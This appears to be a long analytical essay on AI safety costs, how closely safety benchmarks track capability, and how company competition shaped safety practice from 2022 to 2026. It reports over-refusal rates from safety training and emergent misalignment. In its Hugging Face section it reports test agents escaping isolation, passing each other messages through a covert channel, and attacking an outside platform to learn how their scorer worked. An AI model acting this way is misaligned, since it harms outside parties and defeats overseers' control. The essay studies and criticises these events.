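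A new method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on safety tests from 65.8 to 94.3, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 73.4 to 73.8. Five competing methods lowered the second average by 0.8 to 9 points. With the new method, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points, and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. By late 2026, a developer with a good method could make a reasoning model much safer with little or no loss on standard tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

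### Time, compute and refused requests

Alignment has several other costs that test scores don't measure, and compute is the smallest. Ouyang and colleagues report that the main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used about 65 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work by a computer that performs a million billion operations a second). GPT-3's pretraining had used 3,640, so alignment added less than 2 per cent to the compute. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a rough guess that alignment cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, once staff and raters are included. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model.

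Delay may matter more in a race. According to the same essay, OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through alignment training, and later about three, because it could reuse data and code. Companies also spend time testing models before release. The delay could grow again, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to judge.

One drawback of safety training that customers notice is that models refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured how often a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmless requests, many of which superficially resembled harmful ones. The rate was 5 per cent before safety training and 48 per cent after. Extra training on harmless requests lowered the rate to 22 per cent, still more than four times the original. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, since most of their requests don't look dangerous.

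Much of this loss in capability affects specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic safeguard in which separate models screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These models wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of questions in a general chemistry test but 26 per cent in a graduate-level one. Larger screening models generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce them by spending more on compute.

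Better judgement can also reduce refusals without making a model much more permissive. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three of Anthropic's Claude models responded when asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent of the toxins but only 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins, so its customers lost no work to refusals but also got no protection from them.

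A small loss of usefulness can matter when customers can easily switch. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10 per cent alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Its example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two competitors with fewer restrictions, became more widely used. The products differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions.

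### Which safety tests track capability

If safety and capability often improve together, a developer can present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to combine each model's scores into the single number that best captured the differences between the models, accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety test, with a higher safety score always meaning a safer model, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings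 are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting tricks that people write to get round refusals | −31% |
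| Avoiding unethical conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 68 per cent on average. By that standard, the first three tests are effectively capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. A developer that cared only about capability would still improve on those, but it would not automatically improve on the others, and on some it would get worse.

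More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they flattered users more. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had already distinguished understanding people's values from acting on them, although Ren and colleagues cautioned against relying on such distinctions without measurements.

The correlations describe a set of models from different developers and need not hold for others. A developer that trained its most capable model hard against flattery could reverse the pattern. The weapons result also follows partly from how the test is scored, since models score worse for having dangerous knowledge and capable models know more.

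A test that tracks capability across models can still detect a real change when the underlying model stays the same. In later measurements from *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, stronger alignment raised both models' scores on the misconceptions test by five to seven points, even as the models got worse at mathematics.

More recent work by Sun and colleagues found that safe reasoning didn't come with capability. They scored several large models on whether they reasoned safely about harmful requests, as well as on their final answers. All gave safe answers at least 94 per cent of the time, but their reasoning differed far more. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest general knowledge score, reasoned safely in only 35 per cent of cases. DeepSeek's R1 did so in 38 per cent of cases before safety training and 73 per cent after it, while its general knowledge barely changed.

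### When behaviour changes and skill remains

These results are also relevant to whether a model's safety can be changed separately from its capability. After safety training, Sun and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model had nearly the same general scores as before, but its safety had changed a great deal.

The first two rows of Huang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence. Reasoning training raised accuracy by 23 points and more than tripled the share of harmful answers, though nobody had set out to make the model harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same kind of damage using training data with no harmful content, mostly worked problems in mathematics and general reasoning.

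Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out when training for skill should leave safety unchanged. In the method they studied, a model receives a reward for each answer that a computer verifies as correct, and a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each way of responding by e^(*g*/β), where *g* is how often that way succeeds, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

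If safe and unsafe ways of responding succeed equally often, the share of safe responses stays the same. If both start out equally common but the safe ways succeed 50 per cent of the time and the unsafe ways 70 per cent, the share of safe responses falls from 50 to 12 per cent when β is 0.1. Cho and colleagues found that models trained in this way on mathematics and code stayed as safe or became safer on five sets of harmful requests. Their condition of equal success is plausible for mathematics, where a correct answer rarely requires anything dangerous, but less plausible for tasks that a model can finish faster by breaking a rule.

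A small amount of training can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to that training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how later researchers produced it in three families of models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The smallest kind of correction, which adjusts 8,192 numbers out of 16.8 million in the earlier example, was enough to produce the effect.

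In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 41 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56 to 46 per cent. Without retraining the model, the researchers then adjusted its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, which they had taken from the original model. This raised the honesty score above its original level and reduced misaligned answers to between 21 and 24 per cent.

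These figures measure behavior rather than capability, so by themselves they establish only half of what separability requires. That such a small correction is enough suggests that most of a model's knowledge survives. But a small change to the parameters can have large effects, so only capability tests can settle the question. Huang and colleagues ran such tests on their reasoning models, which makes their result better evidence of separability.

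Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varied widely between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict where it would go wrong. They looked for training schedules that would teach the narrow task equally well with less damage, but found no strong ones. In models like these, conduct and skill can change separately, but a developer can't always change one without affecting the other.

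### Which safety work sells itself

Customers pay for models that follow instructions and invent fewer facts. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a far larger model without those qualities. Competition should therefore increase this kind of safety work. But the work produces a directly aligned system, one that does what its user wants, so it doesn't protect other people from that user.

Refusing dangerous requests protects outsiders, but mistaken refusals make a model less useful to customers. Developers can reduce this problem with better methods, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and barely affects capability. The technique it proposes, adding synthetic text to the pretraining data, meets both conditions reasonably well. Meeting them only removes a reason to skip safety work, though, and someone still has to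 want the safer model.

Customers have little reason to pay for protection against rare disasters because they almost never see the difference. Suppose a fault causes serious harm once in every 10 million conversations. A business that has 100,000 conversations a year has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering the fault in a year, so it would hardly notice if the developer fixed it. A developer whose model has a billion conversations a day would face about 100 cases a day and could learn from them, unless the first one did irreversible harm.

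Protection against deception is even harder to sell, because successful deception looks like good service. Raters reward only what they can see, so a model that flatters them or hides a mistake may score better than an honest one. Detecting deception requires work such as inspecting a model's reasoning or testing it in ways it does not detect as tests. This work does not visibly improve the product, and it may reveal a problem that delays the release.

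The race models treat safety as a single quantity with a single effect on performance. If reliability improves a developer's performance but protection against disaster reduces it, competition encourages developers to improve reliability and cut back on that protection. A product can then seem safer to its customers while the risk to everyone else grows. How far this happens depends on whether developers do the safety work that customers don't reward. Some do this work. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

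## What AI companies did under competition, 2022 to 2026

Companies have left a public record of how much unrewarded safety work they do. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to do too little of it, for much the same reasons as Askell and colleagues, because a cautious company may lose customers to a faster rival and much of the harm falls on outsiders. They add that liability is unclear because developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users all share responsibility for what a model does. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well these work over time. They describe companies' incentives but do not measure how far any company has followed them.

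A company can neglect safety even without rivals, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure separately from accidents and corporate indifference. The most useful evidence about competition therefore comes from insiders who cite rivals as the reason for a decision, but there is little of it.

### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Google had similar technology but had mostly kept it from the public. In January 2023, the New York Times described a Google presentation about "recalibrating" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model.

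Bing's chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five questions.

The strongest evidence that rivalry affected these decisions is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, sent to colleagues in March 2023. According to the New York Times, he wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run just because it started first. Microsoft and Google told the newspaper that they had limited the early releases of their chatbots and built filters against harmful content. The email shows an executive citing competition as a reason to put off checks, but it does not show which checks, if any, Microsoft put off.

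Companies also showed some caution in this period. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said that it spent more than six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023, although Microsoft was already using it in Bing by then. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the release might affect the race. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), they predicted that waiting another six months would accelerate the race less, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

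Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic was willing to give up an early lead, but it held Claude back only until others had released similar products.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the new "superalignment" team. OpenAI's computing power was growing fast, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total. If the total grew tenfold, the share would fall to 2 per cent. Still, few companies had promised any specific amount.

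Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share of computing power had never come close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

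Leike ran the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it received. His account is good evidence of neglect, at least by his own standard, but weaker evidence that competition caused it. Products bring in money, so a company without rivals might also give its computers to product teams first. Leike moved to Anthropic later that month, which shows that rivalry can also help safety researchers by giving them another employer.

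Outsiders cannot check how much computing power OpenAI gave the team, because frontier developers do not regularly publish the share they use for safety. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Outsiders also lack comparable figures for safety staff, testing time per model, and companies' internal estimates of risk. With several years of such figures, researchers could see whether a company cut its safety share after a rival released a stronger model, which would test the claim about competition much better than any single resignation does.

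### Less time for testing

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model designed for spoken conversation. techyes.pages.dev's *Openai safety concerns agi* repeats a Washington Post report in which an unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the safety review into one week and said this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the newspaper that the launch "didn't cut corners".

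In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals, though testers may not know why managers set a deadline. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

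The number of days spent testing a model is only a partial measure of how thorough the testing was. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Fifty people working full time could do that in two and a half weeks. But adding testers may not help find a problem that appears only after one person has used a model for two months.

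Some companies also released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on the capabilities and limitations of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. Elon Musk's company xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

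A company may test a model before release and still publish its report late. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and that it was launching models faster as part of an effort to keep up with the industry. Google was fairly direct that rivals affected its schedule, but it did not give this as the reason for the missing report.

### Releases that companies held back

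In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to run more safety tests. Altman pointed out that the company could not take the parameters back after releasing them. OpenAI released the model the following month.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in nearly every major operating system and web browser, for as little as $50 per run. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

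All these decisions delayed or reduced revenue, but they may also have served the companies' interests, since a developer whose model helped criminals break into banks could expect lawsuits and new regulation. The motives behind careful decisions are hard to establish, as are those behind hasty ones.

Some of the restrictions of 2026 came from government. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. These cases show that officials could slow a release, but they are little evidence of whether the companies would have done so themselves.

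Safety work also grew. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which set out which dangers require which safeguards. In August 2024 a safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far that year, nearly doubling in size. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, although they were competing for the same customers.

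Even with this growth, safety could become a smaller part of what companies do. If a safety team doubles while the company triples, its share of staff might fall from 6 per cent to 4 per cent. More safety work might still make models safer, unless the dangers grow faster than the work.

### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its index is the newest broad comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The last column shows the grades for companies' preparations to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

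| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade | Previous grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

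Of the eight companies graded before, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one. The experts praised OpenAI for testing a wide range of risks and using outside testers. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made restraint depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a durable replacement.

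The grades suggest that competition is not the only influence on safety practice. Anthropic and xAI are both American and compete for many of the same customers, yet their scores are two points apart. Competition could still lower everyone's standards while managers' beliefs, money or national rules account for the differences. It may also have the most effect on companies that are behind, as it does in some of the race models. In Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the poor results in the previous edition. Competition could also have contributed to those results, since regulation can limit its effects.

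A bad grade may also partly reflect how little a company disclosed. The institute relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims, and says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies did not answer its survey. Each expert also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences between scores mean little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

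In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Hundreds of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. An OpenAI team noticed message activity and forbidden internet access late that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an alert on 27 June also led staff to the message board, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing,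 but the people leading the response did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

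Each agent's task was to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898. The agents soon found a way to work out the codes without breaking in, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got the codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

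The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. The transcripts were so long that they had to rely heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI's earlier training problems and internal investigation were outside METR's remit, so the report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of why the company let it happen.

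OpenAI gives several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. The agents seldom gave up on impossible tasks, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI had also left out protections that it uses in its products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this evaluation. OpenAI did not monitor the models' reasoning during these tests, but it now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations.

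OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some protections: it wanted to know what its models could do without them. But leaving them out made reliable isolation and a quick response to warnings more important. The company already had some of the safeguards it needed, so the failure was largely in how it applied them.

All of these causes could arise without competition. One team saw the message board while another handled the outage, which looks like poor communication. The quick return to testing might reflect pressure to move fast, or a mistaken belief that the problem was solved. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had hacked real systems during testing. This shared problem could come from the race between the companies or from the difficulty of containing capable agents, and the public accounts do not show how much each contributed.

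The incident contradicts one assumption of the 2013 race model, that only the winner's finished system can do harm. The AI model behind most of the attack was for internal research and OpenAI did not intend to release it, so customers could not have protected Hugging Face by choosing a safer product.

### OpenAI slows down

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also delayed the release of Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in the attack but that OpenAI had rated a "Critical" cybersecurity risk.

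The company said its new controls would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 per cent. With a fixed budget, it could do about a sixth less of that training. This alignment tax is much larger than InstructGPT's when both are measured in computing.

eWeek's *OpenAI slows AI development after Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI was facing growing competition and a possible stock-market listing, both of which would normally encourage it to speed up. The pause is therefore real evidence that a company can slow down in the middle of a race. In MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company says that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because of cybersecurity risks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for tools to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and countries, and the heads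 of several rival companies backed a slowdown in September.

OpenAI slowed down after a public failure, while state officials were asking it to preserve documents. It had also committed in its safety framework to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level. It kept working on customer products throughout. The pause is better evidence of how OpenAI responds to an accident than of how much care it takes beforehand, when a rival's next release may seem more urgent than a danger that has not yet materialised.

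### Two resignations and a lawsuit

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

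People who resign have seen things that outsiders have not, and they often give up a lot of money. But employees who think their company is careful enough have no reason to leave in protest, so public resignations are a biased sample of staff opinion. Coxon criticised Anthropic, the company at the top of the scorecard, which suggests a disagreement about how much care the danger requires as well as about what the company did. Robinson's complaint is more directly about how OpenAI worked, but a company's culture can be broken for reasons other than competition.

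California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's disclosures knew of at most about a third of the incidents.

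OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation and the company's stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the state's allegations.

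The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. By comparison, experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The court could count many more violations, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct and change its practices, which would do more to make carelessness expensive.

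Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Florida Attorney General had similarly alleged, in a suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users, that OpenAI put speed to market and commercial gain first. A company with no rivals could also want to grow quickly. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over emails and planning documents that could show whether OpenAI's managers were thinking about rivals when they decided how to run the tests.

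## Whether one careful developer can change the race, 2021 to 2026

In the simplest race models, a team that takes extra care makes it easier for a less careful team to win. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on the more hopeful theory that a company could make its rivals more careful by carefully building some of the most capable AI models itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top.

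Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the premise that the danger of AI depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If someone is going to build it anyway, a careful company may do more good by taking part than by staying out. Amodei's standard for success is that the overall risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. A company could be the most careful in the industry and still fail this standard by making everyone else go faster.

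### How a careful company might influence its rivals

One way a careful developer can change the race is by publishing its safety methods. A rival can copy a technique for much less than it cost to invent, and Anthropic reports that some companies now screen for help with biological weapons in much the same way it does. But rivals are less likely to adopt published protections that slow a model down or drive customers away.

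Amodei puts more weight on recruitment. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. The evidence is his recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. Recruits' influence also depends on researchers being scarce. They would have much less bargaining power if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, which is one of the company's warning thresholds.

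Amodei claims less for customers, saying only that a similar effect sometimes occurs, which fits their limited interest in protecting outsiders.

A company at the frontier can give lawmakers evidence. It sees new dangers early, and if it adopts a safeguard and stays in business, its rivals can't easily argue that the safeguard is unaffordable.

Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and has also made many mistakes.

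### How safety frameworks spread

The best test of the theory so far began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic committed to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would delay training or release.

OpenAI published a broadly similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, counts this as a success. It adds that the ideas behind these frameworks helped shape laws in California and New York and the European Union's codes of practice for AI, which require developers to publish their own frameworks.

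The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but there were other influences. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped develop the idea. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for governments to ask for frameworks, since they could point to a company that already had one, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without it.

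Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It acknowledges that this did not work, and that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

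### Whether the frameworks bound anyone

A safety framework changes the race only if a company follows it when doing so is expensive. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included models that screen for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its framework pushed staff to develop better screening than they otherwise would have. This is fair evidence that the framework affected the company's conduct, though Anthropic also says the costs were reasonable.

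Anthropic also had small lapses. In its log of changes to the policy, it admits that one round of tests in the first year finished three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, however, and some of the protections it had in mind, such as security against the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for one company to achieve. An unconditional promise to have them in place could have forced it to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

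On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It cited the ambiguity of the thresholds, the lack of government action and the difficulty of meeting the higher standards alone. Still, Anthropic kept the old policy only until following it looked likely to become very burdensome.

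### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

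Earlier versions also had exceptions of this kind. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly. In the 2024 version, it could lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written exceptions too, but the three companies' terms differ considerably.

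| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What permits weaker safeguards** | The company's own plans apply whatever rivals do. The stricter industry standard binds it only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead. | A rival develops or releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI judges that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. | No specific event. The company says that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
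| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The board and an independent trust must also approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role. | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee. | Internal safety and compliance councils. |
| **What the company must disclose** | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to press for regulation. | That it has relaxed its safeguards, with information to support its claim that they are still stronger than the rival's. | Nothing specific about a relaxation. It aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious danger that it has not dealt with. |

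All three companies give much the same reason, which is that one developer's safeguards prevent little harm if others don't have them. OpenAI adds that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom.

This reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company's refusal prevents little. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because each careless company adds its own risk of losing control of a system, however careless the others are. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind, and other companies' safeguards could not have replaced OpenAI's.

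OpenAI's terms also leave room for it to weaken its safeguards a lot. If its safeguards scored 8 on some scale and a reckless rival's scored 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met.

Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a very capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained before going ahead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable can make such an argument, and it would have to match their precautions. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it can do so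 at a similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay anything for this.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the dangerous case in the race models. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to.

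In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. A defender could reply that a promise the company would break under pressure gives false reassurance. Conditional promises can also work well in an assurance game, but only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

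Requiring the trust's approval is a real addition, since the trust exists to represent the public interest rather than the shareholders'. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

### Anthropic's steps in autumn 2026

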